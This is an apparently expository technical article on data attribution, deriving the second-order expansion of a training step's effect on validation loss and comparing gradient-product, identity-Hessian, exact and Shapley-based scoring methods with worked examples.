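# Second-order expansion of a training update's effect on validation loss, and replacing the Hessian with the identity in data attribution

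## Training updates, validation loss and the Hessian

Data attribution scores each training example by its effect on the trained model's behaviour. One family of methods does this during training by estimating, for each update, how much each example in it raised or lowered the model's loss on separate validation data. The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its slope and curvature there. For a model with many parameters, the slope is a list of numbers called the gradient, and the curvature is a square table of numbers called the Hessian matrix. Ordinary training already computes gradients, but the Hessian of even a small language model is too large to store in practice, and researchers disagree about what to use instead. One common choice is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

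### One step of training

A neural network computes an output from its input using adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is used repeatedly in experiments on this subject and has about 124 million parameters. The symbol θ denotes the full list of parameters, so each setting of GPT-2 small is a point in a space of about 124 million dimensions. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next.

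The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. The per-example gradient g_i is the gradient of the loss on training example i alone.

Stochastic gradient descent draws a small random group of examples, the batch B, adds up their gradients and moves the parameters a short way against the sum:

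θ′ = θ − η Σ_{i∈B} g_i

The learning rate η sets the size of the update. For fine-tuning language models, it is around 10⁻⁴, according to *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues, 2026). Most software averages the gradients instead of adding them. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) includes the division by the batch size in η to keep the formulas short, and the formulas here do the same.

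Many language models are instead trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step using a running record of how large its gradients have been. If that record is treated as fixed during a step, the rescaling multiplies the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner P, which is the identity for plain gradient descent. Whether P is the identity is unrelated to replacing the Hessian with the identity, because P is part of the optimizer's step and the Hessian describes the curvature of the loss where the step begins.

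### Which examples lowered the validation loss

A model can lower its training loss by memorising its training data, so developers also measure the loss on examples kept out of training. This is the validation loss, L_val, and its gradient at the current parameters is the validation gradient, g_val. The validation data need not resemble the training data. *GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), which introduces a method for choosing training data, fine-tuned language models on general instruction data and used between 5 and 16 validation examples from the target task.

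The gain of an update is the reduction in validation loss that it causes:

gain = L_val(θ) − L_val(θ′)

A positive gain means the update lowers validation loss. Sign conventions differ, even between papers that share authors. *GREATS* uses the gain, while *Data Shapley in One Training Run* uses the change in loss, which is the negative of the gain. All results below appear as gains, with signs converted where necessary.

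*Traceprop* (2026) lists several reasons to identify which examples produced the gain: debugging, data valuation, curation, copyright and privacy analysis, and removing data from a trained model. Curation is the clearest case. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on part of the Pile, a public text collection that had already been cleaned in several stages, and estimated that about 16% of the text samples raised the validation loss on net. Some of these samples covered subjects far from those in the validation text, and many others were of low quality. If scores are available during training, a developer can also use them immediately, by drawing a large batch and updating only on the examples with better scores.

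A developer could measure an example's effect on validation loss without an expansion by leaving the example out, taking the training step, evaluating the loss, and then restoring the model before testing the next example. But an example's effect depends on which others are in the batch, so leaving out one at a time does not determine which group is best. Trying every group of eight examples out of sixteen would take 12,870 trial updates for each real one, so a formula that estimates the effect would be useful.

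The simplest formula scores each training example separately, by taking the dot product of its gradient and the validation gradient. This is a weakness when the data contain duplicates. *GREATS* (Wang et al.) points out that two copies of a useful example receive the same high score, as though the second copy would improve the model as much as the first. Whether it does so depends on how the validation gradient changes as the parameters move, which the Hessian describes.

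### Curvature as the shape of a valley

The validation Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. Its (a, b) entry measures how fast the slope along parameter a changes as parameter b changes. If the parameters change by a small amount δ, the validation gradient changes by about Hδ.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its validation loss is 50x² + ½y². The loss surface is a long valley, with steep walls in the x direction and a floor that slopes gently in the y direction towards the minimum at x = 0, y = 0. The Hessian is the same everywhere, with 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the parameters are currently x = 1, y = 10, the loss is 100, and its slope is 100 in the x direction and 10 in the y direction.

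Training examples have their own gradients, which may push in any direction. Let one kind of example push the parameters one unit across the valley, towards the floor, and let another kind push them one unit along the valley, towards the low point. The table compares the true gain with two estimates. One uses the slope alone. The other adds a correction for curvature, but takes the curvature to be 1 in every direction, which is what the identity matrix means here. (Over a distance d, a curvature c changes the loss by ½cd² beyond what the slope predicts.)

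| Examples in the batch | True gain | Slope alone | Slope, with identity for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that pushes across | 50 | 100 | 99.5 |
| Two that push across | 0 | 200 | 198 |
| One that pushes along | 9.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Two that push along | 18 | 20 | 18 |

The second example that pushes across the valley carries the parameters over the floor and up the opposite wall, so the pair doesn't reduce the loss. With the identity in place of H, the estimate for that pair is hardly better than one based on the slope alone. Along the valley the identity is exactly right, because the curvature there is 1. Using the identity therefore assumes that the curvature is the same in all directions and that it equals 1. A developer could drop the second assumption by using another multiple of the identity, but no multiple matches both the curvature of 100 across the valley and the curvature of 1 along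 it.

Step length matters as much as shape. When the pushes are only a hundredth of a unit long, the pair that pushes across has a true gain of 1.98, compared with 2 from the slope alone. With steps this short, how one treats H makes little difference, at least to the total gain. Much of the dispute is about whether real training steps are short enough for this to hold.

In a real network, the directions of steep and gentle curvature are the eigenvectors of H. Each combines many parameters, and the curvature along it is its eigenvalue. The valley picture still roughly holds. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) summarises earlier measurements as showing most eigenvalues near zero and a small fraction far from it. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the spectrum of a language model with 70 billion parameters and put the share of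 directions with strong curvature at around one in ten billion. Some of those large eigenvalues were negative, so the loss curves downwards along those directions, unlike in a valley. Granziol measured the Hessian of the loss on ordinary text collections, but a language model's validation loss is the same kind of loss on other text, so there is no obvious reason to expect its curvature to be more even across directions.

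### The size of the matrix

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter, so a model with 124 million parameters has a Hessian with about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up about 61 petabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for the parameters themselves. The matrix is symmetric, so only half of it needs to be stored, but that half would still fill the memory of more than 380,000 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Wang and colleagues in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* trained their model on one such processor. The Hessian also changes as the parameters move, so a stored copy would go out of date. Memory grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the work of inverting the matrix grows with the cube (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*).

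Attribution can still use the true Hessian, because it needs only the Hessian's effect on particular gradients, and a program can compute the product Hv of the Hessian with a vector v without forming H. One method is to differentiate a gradient a second time. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) instead shifted the parameters slightly forwards and backwards along v, computed the gradient at both points and divided the difference by the distance between them. This takes about as much computation as two gradients, and they applied it to models with up to 100 billion parameters. The practical objection to the exact Hessian is therefore the running time and engineering effort it requires in a training loop with thousands of steps.

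### Three different replacements

May one, then, replace this matrix by the identity? The question has three meanings in the literature, because curvature enters attribution in three places.

- In the expansion of a single update, the identity can stand for the validation Hessian H. The estimate keeps a correction for overlap between examples, but measures the overlap by an ordinary product of their gradients.
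- In an influence function, which estimates how a finished model would change if an example had more or less weight in training, the identity can stand for the inverse of the training Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The score then shrinks to a product of two gradients, with no curvature left in it.
- When one follows the effect of an example through the rest of training, each later step multiplies the change in the parameters by a factor (I − ηH_t), where H_t is the training Hessian at that step. To put the identity for the whole factor is to set H_t to zero, so that the change passes through later training unaltered.

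*GREATS* can replace the Hessian with the identity within a single update, because its algorithm has an "identity" setting as well as an "exact" one. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) describes the resulting objective as second-order with an identity Hessian. For influence functions, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested GradSim, which sets the training Hessian, and therefore its inverse, to the identity. The factors for later steps appear in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), which considers what the final model would have been if one update had left out a given example. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, showed that TracIn, a popular method, lacks the Hessian term that this calculation requires.

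TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, sums the dot products of training and validation gradients over the steps in which an example was used. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) derives it from a first-order expansion, which has no Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues trace GradSim to the same 2020 work but describe it as setting the Hessian to the identity. Both descriptions are correct, because an influence function reduces to a dot product of gradients when H = I, while a one-step expansion does so when H = 0. A poor result for GradSim is therefore evidence against leaving curvature out of an influence function. It has little bearing on the overlap correction in *GREATS*, which GradSim does not include.

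Sign conventions also differ between papers. Zhu and Cangelosi define influence as the change in test loss when an example gains weight, so a positive value means the example is harmful. Sindlinger and colleagues define it by removing the example, which reverses the sign.

### Four positions on the validation Hessian

The dispute over a single update concerns the validation Hessian alone, and there are four positions on it.

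One option is to drop the Hessian and score examples by gradient products, as TracIn does, on the grounds that the learning rate is small enough for curvature not to matter. Another is the identity approximation, which replaces the Hessian with the identity and still penalizes redundant examples with little extra computation. *GREATS* adopts it for speed. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang et al.) uses the same assumption to connect its method to the second-order expansion, but calls it "a strong simplification" for large language models. A third option is to compute the Hessian's effect exactly without storing the matrix, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* does with one additional backward pass per update. A fourth is to use a structured approximation such as K-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. Within data attribution, K-FAC and related methods have mostly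 been used for influence functions. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) studies how the quality of the approximation affects influence scores, but evidence from that setting needs some adaptation before it applies to a single training step.

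## The effect of one update, expanded to second order

Let S be any subset of the batch, and write G_S for the sum of its gradients, Σ_{i∈S} g_i. Training on S alone moves the parameters along a straight line from θ to θ − ηG_S, so the validation loss along the way depends on a single number, the step size s:

φ(s) = L_val(θ − sG_S)

At s = 0 the slope of φ is −G_S·g_val, because the parameters move against G_S. Its second derivative there is G_SᵀHG_S, which measures how the validation loss curves along the line. Taylor's theorem gives φ(η) = φ(0) + ηφ′(0) + ½η²φ″(0) + O(η³), and the gain is φ(0) − φ(η), so

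gain(S) = η G_S·g_val − ½η² G_SᵀHG_S + O(η³)

The last symbol stands for a remainder that shrinks like the cube of the learning rate η, so halving η divides it by about eight. The remainder also grows with the cube of the length of G_S and with how fast the Hessian changes along the line. It is zero if the loss is exactly quadratic.

The same expansion appears in work on choosing learning rates. Bu and Xu (2024), in *Gradient Descent with Generalized Newton's Method*, point out that the first-order part alone sets no limit on how far to step, since it promises twice the gain for twice the learning rate. With the quadratic part included, and with slope and curvature both positive, the best learning rate along the line is

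η* = G_S·g_val / G_SᵀHG_S

The quadratic part is η/(2η*) times the size of the first-order part, so it cancels half of the first-order gain at the best learning rate η* and all of it at twice η*. A learning rate is therefore "small" if it is small relative to η*. At a tenth of η*, ignoring curvature overstates the gain of the whole update by about 5%. Bu and Xu estimate η* without computing a Hessian, by fitting a parabola to the loss at the current parameters and at one step forwards and one step backwards. They adjust the learning rate only if the fitted slope and curvature are positive and the parabola fits well.

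These formulas use the same η for every training subset, so leaving an example out shortens the step. In software that averages over the remaining examples, leaving one out would also give each of the others more weight.

### Self terms and interaction terms

Multiplying out G_SᵀHG_S gives one product for every ordered pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. Because H is symmetric, g_iᵀHg_j equals g_jᵀHg_i, so each pair of different examples appears twice and the factor of ½ cancels the doubling:

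gain(S) ≈ Σ_i (η g_i·g_val − ½η² g_iᵀHg_i) − Σ_{i<j} η² g_iᵀHg_j

The bracket is the gain that example i would produce if it were the only example in the update. Its second part, ½η² g_iᵀHg_i, is the self term. Where the loss curves upwards, the slope flattens as the parameters move, and the self term takes off the gain that the initial slope wrongly promised. The quantity η² g_iᵀHg_j is the interaction term for the pair i and j. For a batch of two, rearranging the formula gives

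η² g_iᵀHg_j ≈ gain({i}) + gain({j}) − gain({i, j})

The interaction between two examples is the sum of their separate gains minus their gain when used together. One could measure it with three trial updates, without computing second derivatives.

A batch of 16 examples has 16 self terms and 120 interaction terms. If all 16 gradients are equal, the interactions make up 15/16 of the quadratic part. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, positive and negative interactions largely cancel, and the self terms can make up most of it. The error from ignoring one kind of term therefore depends on how similar the gradients in the batch are.

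Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, studied the gap between individual and joint effects in language models. They compared two ways to score a group of examples. One takes a separate step on each example and averages the results, and the other takes a single step along the group's average gradient. To first order the two scores are equal. At second order the gain from the joint step is larger by

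½η² Tr(HC)

where C is the covariance matrix of the gradients within the group and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Tr(HC) is the spread of the gradients, weighted by curvature. Where curvature is positive, the joint step does better because the average gradient leaves out the sideways pushes on which the separate steps overshoot.

Jiao and Xiong tested this with actual updates. They built groups of synthetic training examples whose average individual scores were almost identical, but the groups' joint scores covered a much wider range. The diversity of the gradients in a group predicted the size of the gap between joint and individual scores fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.63 across two datasets and several group sizes. The trial steps used AdamW, whose rescaling depends on the gradient it receives, so some of the gap may come from the optimizer rather than the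 curvature of the loss.

### The gain from adding one more example

A method that builds a batch one example at a time needs the marginal gain, which is the extra gain from adding example i when the set S is already chosen. Adding g_i to G_S changes the quadratic form by 2g_iᵀHG_S + g_iᵀHg_i, so

gain(S ∪ {i}) − gain(S) ≈ η g_i·g_val − η² g_iᵀHG_S − ½η² g_iᵀHg_i

The middle term is the sum of the interactions between i and everything in S. Wang and colleagues derive the same three terms in *Filter-then-Weight*, with a weight on each example.

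The formula in *GREATS* has only two of them:

η g_i·g_val − η² g_iᵀHG_S

The self term is missing because of where Wang and colleagues linearize. They imagine a "virtual model" that has already trained on S, with parameters θ − ηG_S. Adding example i moves this model a further −ηg_i. To first order around the virtual model, the extra gain is η times the dot product of g_i with the validation gradient there. This approximation treats the loss as linear over example i's own step, so it drops the self term. Computing the validation gradient at the virtual model takes a lot of computation, so they expand it to first order as g_val − ηHG_S, which introduces the interaction terms. Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching*, describe the formula as the result of two successive first-order expansions.

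Agrawal and colleagues also gave an objective for whole sets that reproduces the version of the rule with the identity in place of H. It is the usual quadratic expression plus a linear term whose coefficients are half the diagonal entries of the matrix of gradient products. Because each example is either in the set or out of it, this term exactly cancels the self terms. Maximising the *GREATS* objective therefore means maximising the second-order gain with every self term added back.

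The two-term formula omits the self term, which is of order η² like the interactions, so it is not a complete second-order approximation. When S is empty, the formula reduces to the plain gradient product, so the first example chosen is the same as in a method with no Hessian. Where curvature is positive, the formula overestimates the gain from examples with large gradients in steep directions. In the valley from the previous section, a single example that pushes two units across has a true gain of zero, but the formula gives 200. Omitting the self term matters most for the early choices, because interactions accumulate as the set grows while each candidate has only one self term. If the candidates' self terms are about equal, leaving them out does not change the ranking.

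### A duplicate against a new direction

A small example shows the size of each term. Let the validation loss be ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²). This loss is quadratic, so the second-order formulas are exact. At w = (1, 10), the loss is 10, the validation gradient is (10, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. The learning rate is 0.05. The batch has three examples. The first two are identical, with g₁ = g₂ = (4, 0), and the third has g₃ = (0, 33).

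Suppose that example 1 is already in the set. The table sets out what each of the other two would add.

| | Example 2 (the duplicate) | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First-order gain | 2.0 | 1.65 |
| Self term | 0.2 | 0.136 |
| Gain if used alone | 1.8 | 1.514 |
| Interaction with example 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Marginal gain after example 1 | 1.4 | 1.514 |

The duplicate has a larger gradient product than example 3 and gives a larger gain when used alone. Once example 1 is in the set, example 3 adds more than the duplicate, because the slope in the duplicate's direction has already fallen from 10 to 8. Example 1 and its duplicate give a total gain of 3.2, while examples 1 and 3 give about 3.314. The first-order predictions for these pairs are 4.0 and 3.65, respectively.

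With the exact Hessian, the *GREATS* formula gives 1.6 for the duplicate and 1.65 for example 3. These values lead to the right choice here, by a margin of 0.05 instead of about 0.114.

The reversal depends on the learning rate. As η falls, the first-order gains shrink in proportion to it and the curvature terms shrink faster. Below a learning rate of about 0.038, the duplicate is the better second choice, and the plain gradient products rank the two candidates correctly. At 0.05, the quadratic part for the whole batch is only about 17% of the first-order gain, but it can still determine which example to pick.

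### What the sign of an interaction means

The interaction between two examples is subtracted from the gain, so a positive interaction means the examples are partly redundant, and a negative one means each makes the other more valuable. The sign comes from g_iᵀHg_j, which is a sum over the eigenvectors of H. Each term is the curvature along an eigenvector times the components of g_i and g_j along it. A direction of positive curvature therefore adds to the interaction when the two components have the same sign and subtracts from it when they have opposite signs.

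For exact duplicates, the interaction is twice the self term. If the validation loss curves upwards along their shared gradient, the second copy reduces it by less than the first does, as in the example above.

Opposed gradients reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose we add a fourth training example with gradient (−4, 0), whose update undoes that of example 1. Its gain when used alone is −2.2. If it is already in the set, the marginal gain of example 1 rises from 1.8 to 2.2, because the parameters have moved up the wall to where the slope is steeper. The fourth example is still not useful, since the two updates cancel and the pair has a total gain of zero. The interaction is negative only because example 1 now repairs damage done by the fourth.

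Negative curvature reverses this effect. If the curvature along w₁ were −10 and the slope were still 10, the first copy would reduce validation loss by 2.2 and the second by a further 2.6, because the slope gets steeper with each step. Wang and colleagues describe the correction in *GREATS* as a penalty on similarity, but it is a penalty only where curvature along the shared direction is positive. Granziol found some large negative eigenvalues in a language model, which shows that negative curvature is possible but doesn't establish how often training gradients point in those directions.

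The dot product of two gradients also doesn't determine the sign of g_iᵀHg_j. The gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero, so a method that compares only angles would treat them as unrelated. But with the example's Hessian, g_iᵀHg_j is 9.9, because the gradients have the same sign along the high-curvature direction and opposite signs only along the low-curvature one.

The signs of the interactions also determine whether greedy selection has a guarantee. Greedy selection adds the example with the largest marginal gain at each round. For some objectives, the resulting set is certain to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee requires that adding an example never lowers the objective, and that an example's marginal gain never rises as the set grows, a property called submodularity. In the second-order expansion, adding j to the set lowers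 the marginal gain of i by exactly their interaction, so the objective is submodular only if no pair has a negative interaction. A batch with opposed gradients will usually violate this condition.

Adding an example can also lower the objective. Agrawal and colleagues describe a candidate whose gradient is nearly orthogonal to the validation gradient but very similar to the gradients of examples already chosen, so it has almost no first-order gain and a large penalty. They recover a weaker guarantee by giving each example a non-negative weight, which the method can set to zero if the example would do harm. Without such a change, greedy selection is still a reasonable heuristic, but the 63% bound doesn't apply to it.

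### Dividing the gain among the examples

An example's marginal gain depends on the order in which examples are added to the batch. In the worked example, the first of two identical copies has a gain of 1.8 and the second has a gain of 1.4. This complicates attribution, which has to give each example a single score, but it doesn't prevent us from choosing a batch.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players, averages over the orders. Put the examples in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with its marginal gain at the moment it joins. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a batch B of n examples, an equivalent definition is

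φ_i = (1/n) Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} [average of gain(S ∪ {i}) − gain(S) over all sets S of k other examples]

It is the only rule with four properties:

- An example that never changes the gain scores zero.
- Two examples with the same effect on every set score the same.
- The scores of all the examples add up to the gain of the whole batch.
- If the gain is a sum of several parts, the scores for the parts add up to the scores for the sum.

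Computing the value directly means evaluating the gain of every subset, of which a batch of 16 has 65,536. Wang and colleagues proved in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the second-order expansion makes this unnecessary. The proof is short when put in terms of orders. At the moment example i joins, its marginal gain is

η g_i·g_val − ½η² g_iᵀHg_i − Σ_{j before i} η² g_iᵀHg_j

The first two terms are the same in every order. In the last, any other example j comes before i in exactly half of all orders, since reversing an order swaps the two. On average, then, i bears half of its interaction with each other example, and j bears the other half:

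φ_i = η g_i·g_val − ½η² g_iᵀHg_i − ½ Σ_{j≠i} η² g_iᵀHg_j

The self term and the halved interactions now have the same coefficient, so they combine into a single sum over the whole batch:

φ_i = η g_i·g_val − ½η² g_iᵀH Σ_{j∈B} g_j

The published proof counts subsets instead of orders. Among the sets of k other examples, a fraction k/(n − 1) contain j, and averaging over k from 0 to n − 1 again gives one half. *Filter-then-Weight* (Wang et al.) uses the shortcut that a random set of predecessors contains, on average, half of the remaining gradients. Each version relies on the quadratic formula having no interactions among three or more examples.

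The vector HΣ_j g_j is the same for every example in the batch, so one Hessian-vector product, followed by a dot product with each example's gradient, gives all the scores.

In the worked example, the two copies score 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6 each, halfway between 1.8 and 1.4. Example 3 has no interactions and scores about 1.514. The three scores add up to about 4.714, the true gain of the full update, which moves the parameters to (0.6, 8.35) and lowers the loss from 10 to about 5.286. Scoring each example by how much the gain would drop without it gives 1.4, 1.4 and 1.514. These scores leave 0.4 of the gain unassigned because each copy's score subtracts the full 0.4 interaction between the copies.

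The validation gradient halfway through the update is approximately g_val − ½ηHΣ_j g_j, so the closed form for the Shapley score is η times the dot product of g_i with this midpoint gradient. TracIn uses the gradient at the start of the step, and *GREATS* uses an estimate of the gradient at the point that the examples chosen so far would reach. In the example, the midpoint gradient is (8, 0.9175), and its dot products with ηg₁ and ηg₃ are again 1.6 and 1.514.

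A score that divides credit fairly is not necessarily a good guide to selection. The Shapley scores rank both copies above example 3, so a developer who kept the top two would keep the duplicates, which are the worse pair. A positive Shapley score also doesn't imply that removing the example would do harm. Suppose the batch consisted of six copies of example 1. Each would score 0.8, but the total gain would be 4.8, compared with 5.0 for five copies, because the sixth carries the parameters past the minimum of the loss.

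To score examples over a whole training run, Wang and colleagues add up each example's values across all steps, counting zero for any step whose batch doesn't contain it. Apart from the expansion's error, the totals for all examples add up to the full reduction in validation loss over the run. Because each step's gain is measured from the parameters that the actual run had reached, an example's total is its share of the reduction in that run. It doesn't predict how the model would have turned out without the example, since later steps would then have started from different parameters.

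The derivation assumes that the step for a set of examples is the sum of the steps for its members. This holds for plain gradient descent but not for Adam, which rescales the current gradient using a record that includes that gradient. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) therefore derives a closed form only from the first-order expansion, replacing each example's gradient with its update direction. In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang and colleagues keep the second-order form by freezing the preconditioner P at its value from the previous step, arguing that Adam's record changes slowly during fine-tuning. Every g_i in the step then becomes Pg_i, g_val and H are unchanged, and the interaction term becomes η² (Pg_i)ᵀH(Pg_j).

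## The case for gradient products alone

The simplest approach is to leave out the Hessian, on the assumption that real training steps are too short for curvature to matter. Each example's score is then its own gradient product and doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Gradient products take little compute, but it is harder to establish that the steps are short enough to justify ignoring curvature.

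### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi et al., 2020) bases its method, TracIn, on this argument. It starts from an ideal score that involves no approximation. Suppose each training step uses a single example. An example's ideal score is the total reduction in loss on a chosen test example over all the steps that used it. Because each step uses only one training example, the scores add up to the total reduction in that loss over training.

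This definition fails for batches. An update on 16 examples produces one change in loss, and Garima and colleagues saw "no obvious way to redistribute" it among them. The first-order expansion provides a way, because it turns the gain into a sum with one term per example:

TracIn score of i = Σ_{t: i∈B_t} η_t g_i·g_val

The sum runs over the steps t whose batch B_t contains example i, with both gradients taken at the parameters of that step.

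The Shapley value leads to the same formula. If the gain is a sum over examples, each example adds the same amount whichever examples came before it, so averaging over orders changes nothing. Wang and colleagues point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the first-order version of their score, In-Run Data Shapley, is therefore identical to TracIn. (They call the matching quantity "TracIN-Ideal", although Garima and colleagues used that name for the exact loss reductions.) This gives TracIn a justification it did not originally have, since it is the only way to divide the first-order gain that has Shapley's four properties, but it doesn't make the first-order gain more accurate.

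Garima and colleagues considered computing the sum at every step impractical because it would mean replaying the whole training run. Their alternative, TracInCP, computes gradient products at a few saved checkpoints, as though the model had used each example once between one checkpoint and the next. They tested it on an image classifier after giving 10% of the training images a wrong label. They ranked each image by the product of its gradient with itself, which tends to be large for outliers. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and for another attribution method.

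That result shows gradient products can be useful, but it doesn't test the Taylor expansion, because a ranking by gradient length could find wrong labels even if the predicted loss changes were inaccurate. The practical version also adds its own errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, says the ideal score unrealistically assumes one-example batches and plain gradient descent.

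### All the products from one backward pass

Ordinary training never computes the per-example gradients. A backward pass, which works from the loss back through the network's layers, returns only their sum over the batch. Running a separate pass for each example made training GPT-2 small about 18 times slower in Wang and colleagues' tests. They avoid this slowdown with the "ghost dot-product", a technique they adapted from methods for training on private data.

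The technique relies on the form of the gradient in a linear layer. Such a layer multiplies an input vector a, with d₁ entries, by a weight matrix W to give an output s = aW, with d₂ entries. Let b be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to s, which the backward pass already computes to get the gradients for earlier layers. The weight W_jk affects the loss only by adding a_j W_jk to the output s_k, so the derivative for that weight is a_j b_k. The layer's gradient is therefore the matrix of these products, which is the outer product of a and b.

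Let a′ and b′ be the same two vectors for a validation example. The product of the two layer gradients is then

Σ_{j,k} (a_j b_k)(a′_j b′_k) = (a·a′)(b·b′)

For example, if a = (1, 2), b = (3, 1), a′ = (2, 0) and b′ = (1, 1), the two gradients have entries 3, 1, 6, 2 and 2, 2, 0, 0, and their dot product is 8. Multiplying a·a′ = 2 by b·b′ = 4 gives the same result without forming either gradient. In a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, where d₁ = 768 and d₂ = 3,072, this method takes 3,841 multiplications instead of about 2.4 million. Adding the results for all layers gives g_i·g_val.

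One backward pass on the sum of the training and validation losses provides the vectors for every example. Since no example's loss depends on another example's outputs, the derivative of this sum with respect to example i's output is b for example i. The validation example must not affect the update, so the program rebuilds the batch gradient from the saved vectors of the training examples alone, which needs no further pass.

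Text requires one more step. A passage of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words, sends T input vectors through the layer, and its gradient is the sum of T outer products. The product of two such gradients is

Σ_{t,u} (a_t·a′_u)(b_t·b′_u)

where t runs over positions in one passage and u over positions in the other. The program builds one T × T table of input products and another of output-gradient products, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

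The two tables hold 2T² numbers, while a gradient for the layer holds d₁d₂, so the factored route saves memory only if 2T² < d₁d₂. Otherwise, Wang and colleagues recommend forming the layer's two gradients and multiplying them directly, which still takes only one backward pass. Their passages had up to 1,024 tokens, so 2T² was about 2.1 million. GPT-2 small's feed-forward layers only just meet the condition, and its attention layers, with at most 1.8 million weights each, do not. At 2,048 tokens the feed-forward layers would fail it too, although wider models can meet it with longer passages.

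With this technique, training GPT-2 small while scoring every example processed 70.5 examples per second, compared with 76.2 for ordinary training.

### First- and second-order scores on GPT-2

Garima and colleagues proposed checking the first-order formula by comparing the change in loss it predicts at each step with the actual change. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the two had a correlation of 0.978 over updates and 100 test images.

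Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison using GPT-2 small and the Pile in an early version of their paper. They sampled 20 subsets of a batch, measured how much a gradient step on each changed the validation loss, and compared these changes with the estimates from both expansions. They dropped 20% of the errors as outliers, because relative error becomes very large when the true change is close to zero. The table gives these errors and the results of two tests of the scores in use.

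| GPT-2 small | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error at η = 10⁻³ | under 5% | under 2% |
| Relative error at η = 10⁻⁴ | under 10% | under 4% |
| Rank of source text, heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 |
| Rank of source text, similar topic only | 145.6 | 141.6 |
| Training iterations saved by pruning | about 25% | about 25% |

The errors increase as the learning rate falls, although the expansion predicts that dividing η by ten should divide the first-order relative error by about ten and the second-order relative error by about a hundred. Wang and colleagues explain that a smaller learning rate makes the true change in loss much smaller, so dividing by that change inflates the relative error, and that numerical errors hide the improvement.

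The small denominator can't be the whole explanation, because the Taylor error in the numerator should shrink even faster. Rounding could account for the trend. A computer stores each loss to a limited number of digits, so subtracting two nearly equal losses leaves an error that doesn't shrink with the step. But rounding should affect both expansions about equally, and if both learning rates were tried from the same parameters, the curvature term at 10⁻⁴ would be far too small to reduce an error near 10% to one near 4%. These percentages suggest that the first-order formula is roughly right, but they are poor evidence of how its error depends on the learning rate.

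The version that Wang and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 reports different tests. They estimated the true Shapley scores for a batch of 16 at training iteration 3,500 by adding the examples in 1,000 random orders and measuring the loss. At a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴, the scores from both expansions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with these estimates. At 5 × 10⁻³, well above the usual range for pretraining, the correlation fell to 0.79. They also predicted how whole subsets would change the loss. First-order predictions had a rank correlation above 0.94 with the true changes, and the second-order term brought no "notable improvement".

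For the ranking test, they had GPT-4 rewrite training texts with increasing freedom and used each rewrite as the validation data. They then ranked about 320,000 training texts by score to see where the original placed. Both versions of the score ranked the original first for close paraphrases, and its rank differed by only a few places between them for looser ones.

For the pruning test, they removed every text with a negative total score, retrained, and counted the iterations needed to reach a test loss of 3.75. The test uses only the sign of each score, so it is unlikely to distinguish the two versions. Some of the lowest-scoring texts were strings of meaningless numbers or symbols, and a small correction for overlap would rarely make such low scores positive.

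The differences were larger in another test, where they took validation text from one domain of the Pile at a time and measured how over-represented that domain was among the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts. Adding the second-order term raised over-representation from 14.5 to 18.9 for Wikipedia and from 16.3 to 20 for Stack Exchange, but lowered it from 30.5 to 29 for GitHub. Each figure comes from one random batch of validation text, so some of these differences may be noise, but they are still a reason not to assume that the two scores are interchangeable.

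### Gradient steps and Adam's steps

These accuracy tests define the update as a plain gradient step, but Wang and colleagues trained the model with AdamW, a variant of Adam that can take steps of a very different length at the same learning rate. AdamW typically moves each parameter by up to about the learning rate, even where the gradient is tiny. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, moving all 124 million parameters by that much would make a step of length 3.3 or so, while a plain step along a gradient of length 1 would have length 0.0003. Even if AdamW's real step were only a tenth of 3.3, it would be about a thousand times as long as the plain one. The tests therefore don't show that the first-order formula is accurate for the updates that trained the model.

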